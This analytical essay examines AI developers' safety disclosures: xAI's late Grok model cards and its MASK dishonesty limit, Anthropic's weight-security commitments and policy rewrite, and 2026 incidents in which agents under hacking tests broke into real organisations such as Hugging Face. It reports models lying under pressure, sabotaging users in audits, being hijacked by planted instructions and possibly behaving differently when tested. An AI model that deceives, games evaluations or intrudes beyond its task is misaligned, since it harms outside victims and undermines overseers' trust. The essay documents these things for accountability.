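If the criticism had a lasting effect, companies should have published reports for later models before anyone asked. The table lists the disputed releases of 2025, followed by later ones. Two laws complicate the comparison. The European Union's first duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

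| Model | Release | Safety report | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | Early February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | No report |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | 0 or 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 0 |
| *EU duties begin* | *2 August 2025* | | |
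| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| *California's SB 53 takes effect* | *1 January 2026* | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | By 13 October 2026 | At most 13 |

The report dates for the later Gemini models come from Google DeepMind's list, which shows when Google last updated each card, not when it first published it. Updates can only make a card look later than it was, so the delays of zero are reliable, but Argon's delay may have been shorter than the figure given. The list's date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27 June 2025, hides the original dispute, because the first card came out in April and was already late.

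Google was publishing its reports on time by August 2025, which is consistent with the April criticism having had a lasting effect. The parliamentarians' letter can't explain the improvement, because Google published the Deep Think card four weeks before the letter. But the European duties could also explain it, because Google published the card one day before they began and had long known they were coming.

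OpenAI seems to have become less selective since GPT-4.1 about which models get safety reports. It published one with GPT-5 and, in 2026, one for GPT-5.5 Instant, which belongs to its line of everyday models rather than its most powerful reasoning systems. Reports on updates to existing models have been less prompt. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT's default model handles sensitive conversations, such as those with users in mental distress. It seems to have published the safety results later, since they describe the update as already launched.

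A report can be published on time and still leave out important information. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had no results on dangerous capabilities, but the table would have shown zero delay if Google had published it on 25 March. Since January 2026, a company that publishes on release day may also only be obeying the law. The best evidence of a change in habits therefore comes from the months between the April criticism and the new laws, when Google and OpenAI released only a few major models.

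## xAI's missing safety documents for Grok

When critics attacked Google and OpenAI in spring 2025, both companies had at least published safety reports for earlier models. xAI, Elon Musk's company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, had never published one. At the Seoul summit it had promised a safety framework by February 2025. That month it released an eight-page draft and said it would publish an updated version within three months. The Midas Project noticed that xAI had missed this deadline, and *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported the lapse on 13 May. xAI did not publish the final framework until August, so the criticism in May did not get quick results.

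### Grok 4 and its critics

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, with results that put it ahead of rival models on most of the main capability tests. The next day Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, pointed out that it had no model card. Earlier that week an older version of Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", so people were already asking how xAI tested its models.

Two of the most prominent critics worked for competitors. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He complained that xAI had published nothing about dangerous capabilities, and that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". He acknowledged that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but said they at least tested their models and documented the results. Al-Sibai quotes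 both men at length in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible"*. Both critics had an interest in making xAI look bad, but anyone could confirm that the safety report was missing.

Marks also claimed that xAI did nothing to assess safety before release. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a report existed or would come out, and got no answer. Hendrycks's reply made the omission harder to excuse, because if xAI had run the tests, it had results it could have published.

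xAI was more forthcoming about behaviour that users could see for themselves. It apologised for the antisemitic posts. When people found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, xAI explained the cause within about a week and published the instructions it had changed. Even this openness had gaps. xAI had already been publishing Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, and Willison had guessed that certain lines in them caused the antisemitic posts. xAI then blamed other instructions, which it had not published.

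### The August documents

The first safety report, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), is dated 20 August, 42 days after the release. It is seven pages long and covers malicious use of the model and the risk that people lose control of it.

Some of what xAI disclosed, six weeks after the public began using Grok 4, was new and unflattering. xAI wrote that earlier versions of Grok would help with serious crimes. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 60% or 71%, depending on the version, while human experts scored 22%. xAI said it had therefore added filters to block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons.

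It was hard to know how far to trust xAI's reassuring test results. The company reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests in chat, even when users tried to get around its safeguards. About a week later, Stein-Perlman found that Grok 4 still answered a plainly worded request for instructions on making a nerve agent, though it soon stopped. xAI had not released the requests it used, so he could only guess why his result was so different. One possibility is that xAI tested only requests that openly declared a harmful purpose, which are easier for a model to recognise as harmful.

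The card also cites "third-party testing" for the finding that Grok 4 was worse at hacking than a human professional. According to Stein-Perlman, the original version named the UK AI Security Institute as the tester. Within two days, xAI removed the name but kept the finding, without announcing the change or updating the date on the card.

### A limit of one lie in two

In its framework, xAI promised to release a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. The test uses 1,000 questions to measure whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one example, the tester tells the model it is a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a potential visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks a similar question without the pressure to find out what the model believes. If the model's beliefs are consistent and its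 answer to the visitor contradicts them, the answer counts as a lie.

Grok 4 lied 43% of the time on the 1,000-question test, even though xAI had instructed it to be honest. This met the limit, which required a rate below 50%.

Stein-Perlman thought the test had almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. MASK measures whether a model will mislead someone when its instructions encourage it to. People who worry about losing control of AI mainly fear a model that has goals of its own and hides them. Such a model might recognise the test, behave well, and score the same as an honest model. A model could also be honest and still have dangerous goals. He also objected to the limit, because the answers that don't count as lies include refusals and evasions. Grok 2, for example, lied 63% of the time and was honest only 14% of the time.

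xAI (2025) conceded part of this in a revised framework that December, writing that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test. It kept the limit anyway. MASK isn't useless, since users have reason to care whether a chatbot will lie to them on a company's behalf. But someone who read that Grok 4 had met xAI's standard for loss of control would have learned very little about that risk, even though xAI had now published both documents that critics had found missing.

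The limit did at least let outsiders tell when xAI broke it. About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, and reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. It argued that the risk was low because the model was less capable than Grok 4 and meant only for coding, but the framework made no exception for such models. Stein-Perlman noticed the breach, and Drew reported it in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* the week California's governor signed SB 53, a law that requires large developers to follow their own safety policies.

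xAI (2026) then dropped the limit from the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. It also dropped its other numerical limit, under which a model could answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The new framework says that xAI will release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", without giving a number. Perhaps critics had persuaded xAI that the MASK limit was worthless, but then we would expect a better one in its place. The new law had also made it riskier to state a precise limit and miss it. Whatever the reason, it is now much harder for an outsider to show that xAI has broken its policy.

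### What changed between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers more risks than the first report and gives more figures.

| Test | Grok 4, August 2025 | Grok 4.20, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered, without jailbreaks | 0% | 0% |
| Malicious multi-step tasks accepted (AgentHarm) | 14% | 30% |
| Successful attempts to hijack the model (AgentDojo) | 2% | 33% |
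| Dishonesty under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27%, on a modified test |
| Hacking challenges solved (CyBench) | 43% | 53% |
| Sabotage of xAI in simulated scenarios | Not reported | 4% |

The most useful addition was an automated audit, in which a program builds detailed scenarios to draw out bad behaviour. The audit is much more relevant to loss of control than MASK is. The new model sabotaged its user in 14% of the relevant scenarios, down from 23% for Grok 4. But when the system prompt encouraged misuse, the model complied 32% of the time, up from 16%. xAI acknowledged that increase and attributed it to the new model following such prompts more closely.

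xAI was less open about hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task. The success rate rose from 2% for Grok 4 to 33% for Grok 4.20. Readers can see this increase only by finding the first report, because the newer report's table on malicious use has no column for Grok 4, although its tables on loss of control and dangerous capabilities do. The two models may have had different safety instructions during the tests, which could account for some of the increase. xAI did not discuss the increase and still concluded that Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than earlier models.

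The apparent improvement in honesty is also uncertain. xAI tested Grok 4.20 on a modified version of MASK but compared the result with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure it had published for the original version. If xAI didn't retest Grok 4 on the modified version, the two results aren't comparable.

Outside evaluators did more this time, testing an early version of the model for refusals, deceptive behaviour and scheming. But xAI didn't name them or report what they found. The first report had at least given a one-sentence conclusion from outside testing.

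### Whether Grok 4.5 and 4.6 had reports at release

xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026, after its acquisition by Musk's rocket company SpaceX. It launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The date on SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is 14 July, six days later. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, also reported that the model came without a card, but the site seems to use AI-written articles, so the date on the card is better evidence.

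SpaceXAI published the next report on time. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) dates the model's release to 12 August, the date on SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). Five days later the company corrected several results in the card, including those for self-harm and dishonesty. It listed the corrections, unlike the deletion in August 2025, but did not give the old figures, so readers of the new version can't tell how large the errors were.

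SpaceXAI says the main purpose of both cards is to describe the model's capabilities. Neither card includes the sabotage audit or repeats the AgentHarm and AgentDojo tests, on which Grok 4.20 had done worse than Grok 4. But the company added other tests, including new ones for hacking and jailbreaks, and the Grok 4.6 card compares most safety results with Grok 4.5's, even where the newer model did worse.

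The MASK scores also changed, from 27% to 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.9% for Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI had stopped counting answers as lies when the model was obviously playing a role. The zoo example suggests that this correction was reasonable, but it means the drop doesn't show that Grok became more honest.

SpaceXAI wrote in the Grok 4.6 card that the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry was below the safety thresholds in its framework, but the June framework has no numbers to check this against. The company also said that outside evaluators had confirmed its findings on hacking ability, but again did not name them. It did name 14 organisations that it thanked for help with testing, mostly of the model's usefulness. One of them, Scale AI, had tested whether the model refused requests about radiological and nuclear weapons, so an outsider could confirm at least one safety result.

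### Why xAI started publishing

Criticism is the most plausible explanation for the first report. xAI had released earlier models without one, and it published this one six weeks after a scandal and complaints from well-known researchers. The new filters also addressed Barak's complaint about chemical weapons, although any serious safety work would probably have included them. xAI never said it was responding to critics, and it had already promised the framework. EU law is another possible cause, since its duties for developers had begun on 2 August and xAI mentioned in the report that Grok 4 was available to EU customers.

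California's law can't have required the first report, because the governor didn't sign the law until 29 September 2025. By then xAI had also published its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed on 17 November, before the law took effect. These two later cards are some evidence of a lasting change in xAI's habits, though the company may have been preparing for the law by November.

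The law clearly influenced the later documents. xAI updated its framework two days before the law took effect and stated that it complied. But Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that developers must post a report before they make a new frontier model available, so the six-day delay for Grok 4.5 looks like a breach unless SpaceXAI had posted something earlier. xAI has also sued to block a different California law, which requires summaries of training data. According to Sokhansanj's *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), the company argues that this law would expose trade secrets and force it to speak. The lawsuit suggests that xAI doesn't think it has a general duty to be open with the public.

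There is less evidence that customers demanded the reports. Willison had warned that developers wouldn't trust xAI after such mistakes, and businesses building products on Grok have an obvious use for test results. The Grok 4.20 report came out after the model had reached consumers. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20*, a page for business customers, links to a model card and gives a release date one week after the report. That timing is consistent with Google or its customers wanting the report first, but Google may simply link to a card whenever one exists. The reports for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 emphasize capabilities, which also suggests that SpaceXAI had buyers in mind. If so, customers may help keep the reports coming without making them more informative about severe risks.

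## Questions about Anthropic's security claims and commitments

xAI's critics mostly wanted documents that did not exist. Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before any other developer had one, and filled it with unusually specific promises. Its critics could therefore ask whether it was keeping them. The promises about protecting model weights were the hardest to check, because nearly all the evidence sits inside Anthropic and the companies whose data centres it uses.

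### Which thieves the ASL-3 standard covers

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and moves to a higher level as its models become more dangerous. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers, ASL-3 should protect model weights well against non-state attackers, and ASL-4 would protect them against states too. A model needs ASL-3 if Anthropic can't rule out that it would significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Preventing theft matters because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's filters.

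The standard does not cover theft by every kind of attacker. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, quoted the list of attackers in the November 2025 post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic had already narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025 by amending a footnote to exclude more insiders. Anthropic (2026) describes this change as "minor" in its public log of revisions.

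| Possible thief | Before 14 May 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorists | Covered | Covered |
| Corporate espionage teams | Covered | Covered |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Covered | Covered |
| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | Covered | Excluded |
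| Insiders working for a state | Excluded only if highly sophisticated | Excluded |
| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically | Excluded | Excluded |
| About ten other groups with state-level resources | Excluded | Excluded |

Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. The company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need the standard, though it had not established this.

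The next day Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. He had no direct evidence that the company had fallen short of the old standard, but he reasoned that a company that already met it would have had little reason to change it just before it applied. Greenblatt also gave innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or a late security review might have found a weakness that the company temporarily addressed until the rule changed.

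Whether the change was minor depends on how many employees can reach "systems that process model weights", a phrase Anthropic did not explain. Greenblatt thought they might include a large share of the technical staff. If so, the exclusion could also weaken protection against criminals, who were still on the list, because hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. He also pointed out that employees who know about security can judge a company's defences by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves, but once the standard excludes them, they can't object on that basis that the company is failing to meet it.

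Anthropic said it made the change because theft adds little to the risk of amateurs building weapons. Greenblatt disagreed because other people might steal a valuable model for their own reasons, and it could then spread widely. He didn't think the immediate danger was great, and he considered other companies' security promises worse. He also credited Anthropic for publishing a marked-up copy of the policy so outsiders could see exactly what had changed.

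The closest thing to an answer came nine months later from Holden Karnofsky, who had worked mainly on the policy at Anthropic since January 2025. He wrote that people had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was for. Some thought Anthropic was trying to stop even technical staff with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal he called unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it had a less demanding goal, which he believed Anthropic probably met. He didn't say the company had ever been in breach, but his account makes Greenblatt's suspicion more plausible if the stricter reading was correct before 14 May.

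Greenblatt said that criticism of this kind takes a lot of time, and that he had other specific concerns about AI companies that he hadn't made public. A change in a footnote is easy to miss, and few outsiders have both the knowledge and the patience to work out what it means. The number of published complaints about security is therefore a poor measure of how many problems there are.

### Whether Anthropic had defined ASL-4

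The release of Claude Opus 4 started a second argument. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A freelance journalist noticed that it had reached ASL-3 and asked where the definition was. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After the journalist published, Anthropic added that the current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the accusation false for the same reason and said the company had tested the new model against those thresholds before release.

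They were partly talking about different things. A full definition of a safety level needs both a capability threshold and a list of the safeguards it triggers. Version 2.2 had the thresholds, but for the weapons threshold Anthropic wrote only that it expected to require ASL-4 safeguards and would explain them in a future update. It described the aim of ASL-4 security, which was to stop theft by states, but didn't list the measures. Hubinger also gave a wrong example, the AI R&D-4 threshold. In the policy's table, that threshold requires ASL-3 security, and ASL-4 security starts at AI R&D-5.

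The journalist's complaint was fair with respect to the original promise, which had also included tests to give early warning that a model was approaching ASL-4. Anthropic said in its defence that it had changed the promise before it came due. It did not note this change in its list of versions, although it did show it in the marked-up copy. The press question prompted Anthropic to issue a statement quickly, but not to supply the missing safeguards.

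### Habryka's argument about cloud providers

Habryka's post of November 2025 concerned a different group of possible thieves. He argued as follows.

1. Amazon and Google offer Claude in many regions of the world, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer it too. Copies of the weights must therefore sit in a large number of these companies' data centres.
2. The weights are only as secure as the least secure place that holds them.
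3. Anthropic had promised to protect them against corporate espionage teams and had made no exception for teams at its cloud providers.
4. If a senior executive at one of these providers ordered a theft, the team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by altering access logs or redirecting network traffic.
5. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
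6. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

He put the chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think such a theft worth attempting within a year at only about 6%. He didn't regard Anthropic's choice as especially reckless, and he was unsure whether better security there would be good for the world. He cared more about whether the policy meant anything. He thought that if Anthropic had promised to stop corporate spies, it was odd to leave out those at three of the world's largest companies, which had more reason than most to want the weights.

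The fifth step is the main technical question. One participant objected that someone with physical access to a server can't necessarily read what is on it. Amazon has designed its servers so that no employee can read a customer's data, and an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. Habryka answered that people with physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. He also cited a paper in which Anthropic described what data centres would need to do to keep a model confidential, most of which was not yet standard practice. That is reasonable evidence that the protection is incomplete. But ASL-3 requires strong rather than perfect protection, so Anthropic could recommend improvements and still meet the standard.

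The third step depends on what "insider" means. If a cloud provider's executives count as insiders, the May 2025 footnote excludes them and Anthropic has broken no promise. Habryka thought the word plainly meant Anthropic's own staff. The policy gives his reading some support. It lists "internal employees" as the group in question and, in a passage quoted in the discussion, requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the standard even in a partner's environment.

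### What Anthropic's replies settled

Habryka had sent Anthropic much the same argument a month or two before he published it, and the replies on record came after publication. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, opened an account on the forum to thank Habryka for holding Anthropic accountable. He wrote that ASL-3 protections applied in every environment where Anthropic ran its models, including the cloud, and that he couldn't discuss specific partners. Habryka then asked him by email whether this meant that the weights were safe even from the cloud providers' own executives. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern, and added some comments off the record.

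Karnofsky also replied, saying that the attack Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. This is consistent with Clinton's first answer, because Anthropic could apply the standard everywhere even if it didn't cover attacks by certain people. But a reader who saw only that first answer would probably have concluded that the weights were safe from the cloud providers' executives.

The two men then argued about the word "insider". Karnofsky at first defended the broad meaning, citing a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka had asked between five and 15 people, many with some background in security, and reported that nobody outside Anthropic found this reading natural. He estimated that it would expand the group of insiders from 50 to 100 people to 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that so many people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. He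 then conceded that he had been thinking of authorised access all along, but the policy refers to access to *systems* that process weights. He had asked around and still wasn't sure why.

By the end, Karnofsky had defined the standard's scope more clearly than the policy did. It excluded people at a partner company with authorised access to the weights, but covered people who had physical access to the machines and no authorisation. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against the second group. He added that this was not his decision and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security.

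Habryka therefore got a real clarification of what Anthropic was promising, from named officials, within the discussion of a single post. On the scale used for the other cases, it was still only a statement. Outsiders could not find out how many people at the cloud providers had authorised access, what controls the providers had agreed to, or whether anyone had tested those controls by trying to steal the weights from inside a partner's data centre. Clinton had a legitimate reason to keep some of this secret, and Habryka accepted that publishing details could help attackers. But the number of people in an excluded group is of little use to a thief, and publishing it would have done much to settle both Habryka's complaint and Greenblatt's.

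Anthropic has sometimes reported its own failures to follow the policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of model tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Outsiders would have had trouble discovering either. In the same update, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would help avoid rushed work. These admissions make it somewhat more believable that the company would disclose a larger failure. But they posed little risk to its reputation, because Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had created more than minimal risk.

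### Cotra's case for publishing evidence

Many people propose settling disputes like this one with an outside auditor, who could look at the confidential details and report whether the company meets its standard. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, thinks concrete evidence should come first. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence, and to publish as much of it as they can along with their conclusions.

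Cotra gives three reasons for making the evidence public. Companies can learn from each other's methods, which are legally and socially difficult to share in private. Scientists outside AI companies can join the discussion, and they have less to gain from rapid development and as much to lose from a disaster. Readers can also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated thoroughly or was too friendly to the company that gave it access.

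She was writing about the risk that people lose control of AI systems, not about theft, but her first point fits the ASL-3 dispute well. If an auditor had announced in 2025 that Anthropic met the standard, readers would have learned very little unless the auditor also explained whom it counted as an insider. Even Karnofsky hadn't noticed that his reading differed from the text until Habryka pressed him.

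Cotra's remedy is harder to apply to security, because describing how testers got into a data centre could help the next intruder, while describing how a model misbehaved in a test usually does little harm. She accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable, and METR's Hugging Face report explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. An auditor of weight security could similarly publish its definitions, the number of people in each group, the kinds of attack it tried and the places it was not allowed to test, while withholding the weaknesses it found until the company had fixed them.

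### What version 3 withdrew

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. It also removed or weakened several promises that had set the policy apart.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | No such pledge |
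| ASL-3 security | Required | Required |
| Security against theft by states | Required or expected at the highest thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Models that automate AI research | Anthropic must show it has made the risks acceptable | Recommended for the whole industry, at a higher threshold |
| Public assessment of overall risk | None at regular intervals | A Risk Report every three to six months |

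The old pause pledge always had an exception in a footnote, although some news coverage described the pledge as unconditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, traces how the exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, which was a realistic possibility because several companies were developing similar models.

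Version 3 makes this conditional approach the norm. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections whatever other companies do. It will go further if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as ambitious but not binding.

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defended it at length. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to secure the weights against states by then without pausing development for years or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thought that if Anthropic paused alone, its competitors would carry on and the company would look alarmist. A pause might persuade nobody, because evaluators often can't show that a model is safe but can't convincingly show that it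 is dangerous either.

He also argued that the old promises had made Anthropic's risk assessments less trustworthy. If the company concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to stop work, so its staff were under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the model had not. Karnofsky didn't think they had made any unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself. His admission is more credible because it is awkward for the company and he had no need to make it. It is also a reason to be a little more sceptical of the reassuring conclusions Anthropic published under the old policy.

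Karnofsky's account contains some of the best inside evidence on how public promises affect a company. He helped develop the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, and the plan relied partly on companies working hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards. He believes Anthropic made its models much harder to misuse for building weapons than it otherwise would have, because staff in many departments knew that the company had publicly committed to it. He also says that after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, staff who wanted to loosen one were often reminded that the company would have to explain the change in the next edition. He was defending his own work, and outsiders can't check what people said in meetings. But if he is right, a disclosure can restrain a company even when no critic is complaining.

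### The critics' reply

Habryka thought that Anthropic had broken a promise. The policy's text had always allowed revisions, but he said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him to treat it as a firm commitment. He quoted Hubinger, who in 2023 had rebuked a critic for doubting the policy and insisted that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger responded that he had been defending the text as clear, which it was, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change it. His response is accurate but not very satisfying, because someone who asks when a company will pause wants to know what the company will do, and clear wording is little help if the company can replace it before it applies.

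Habryka had also told people for years that Anthropic couldn't protect its weights against states and would change the rule before it had to comply. He said that Anthropic staff had dismissed this and advised him to defer to their security experts. His forecast was better than Anthropic's public position.

Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* judges the new version of the policy on its own terms and finds almost nothing in it that would stop a release. For the most serious risks, Anthropic now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models are safe, but it judges whether its own argument is strong enough. Thezvi points out that so much flexibility requires a lot of trust, and that even people who trust Anthropic may not want OpenAI, Meta or xAI to judge themselves the same way.

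Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead. Their main worries are that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and that Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work.

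The first goals that Anthropic reported meeting show why it is a problem for the company to judge its own progress. In April 2026, less than six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals on its roadmap, which were to launch ambitious research projects on security and to write an internal report on its data retention policies. Both may have been worthwhile, but outsiders can't see how ambitious the projects are or read the internal report.

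### Whether criticism played a part

Pressure from critics can't have started the rewrite, because Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, three months before Greenblatt's complaint and nine months before Habryka's. He attributed the rewrite mainly to flaws in the original design.

There is better evidence that criticism affected its direction, though not as the critics would have wanted. During the argument over "insider", Karnofsky told Habryka that he would press for clearer wording in the next version, but also that the exchange had helped persuade him that so much specific detail was probably a mistake. Three months later Anthropic published a policy with fewer specific promises. Karnofsky already leaned toward less detail, so Habryka's post probably made only a small difference. Still, the evidence from Anthropic is stronger than the evidence from xAI, because a company official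 said publicly that the dispute had influenced him. xAI removed its numerical limits after critics caught it breaking one, but never explained why.

This doesn't mean that Habryka should have kept quiet. He wanted Anthropic to promise only what it would do, even if that was less impressive, and he had suggested adding an explicit exception for the large cloud providers to the policy. On that view, removing an unachievable security standard made the policy more honest, even though Anthropic was promising less.

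Criticism clearly caused one small set of changes. In version 3.1 of its policy, published in April 2026, Anthropic reworded two passages because, it said, readers had noted that they could be clearer. It specified that the threshold for automated research refers to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. It also stated that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. This addresses fears that Anthropic had ruled out pausing, but it doesn't commit the company to anything. Anthropic stressed that neither change significantly altered the policy's substance.

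A more substantial revision on 29 April gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This partly addresses the complaint that Anthropic assesses itself. But Karnofsky had written on the day of the rewrite that Anthropic was already arranging an outside review of its first report, so the company may have been moving toward outside review anyway. By July 2026 the policy had reached Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fourth revision in less than five months.

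### The pledges removed from the website

Anthropic announces and dates the changes to its scaling policy. It was less careful with the White House pledges it removed from its website in 2025, although a co-founder later said the company would still honour them.

The scaling policy offers some support for that assurance. In the version that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic still cited the White House commitments and wrote that the policy helped to satisfy them. The company had therefore not disowned the pledges, and it may have removed them only to tidy the website. But readers of the website would not have known that, and the explanation came only after an outside group compared the old and new pages. Outside groups can check any public promise this way, but without inside access they can't check the security of weights in a partner's data centre.

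## Hacking incidents that AI companies disclosed in summer 2026

Outsiders argued about Anthropic's security for months without learning whether anyone had breached it. In July 2026 the public learned of a different kind of failure, in which AI models being tested on their hacking ability broke into real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The models were working as agents, which means they carried out long tasks without a person approving each step.

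By the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed at least one such intrusion. Several happened in tests built by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for AI developers. A dash in the table marks a missing date.

| Intrusion | Developer found out | Victim found out | Public disclosure | What came before the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | 20 July | By 13 July, on its own | Hugging Face 16 July, OpenAI 21 July | The victim's public notice |
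| Claude models at three organisations, from April | 23 to 24 July | From 27 July, when Anthropic began notifying them | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI model in an Irregular test | 29 July | — | By 7 August | Irregular's warning to OpenAI |
| Meta model in an Irregular test | — | — | First week of August | Anthropic's naming of Irregular |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | August | By early September | Early September | Preparation for METR's review |
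| Google model in a test in May | — | — | September | A Wall Street Journal report |

### How OpenAI learned that it was the attacker

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, it reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent had reached some of the company's internal datasets and credentials. The company said it had hired forensic specialists and informed the police, but didn't know which AI model the attacker had used.

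OpenAI apparently didn't suspect its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later an internal alarm led OpenAI to investigate an attack on its own systems, and it found some Hugging Face credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes what happened next, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that the two attacks were the same.

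OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility the next day. It could decide how much to say, but it could hardly have stayed silent for long. The break-in had been public for five days, the police had a report of it, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) had covered it the day before. Hugging Face presumably also knew by then whose agents had used the credentials. The admission is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would disclose an intrusion nobody else had noticed.

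### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

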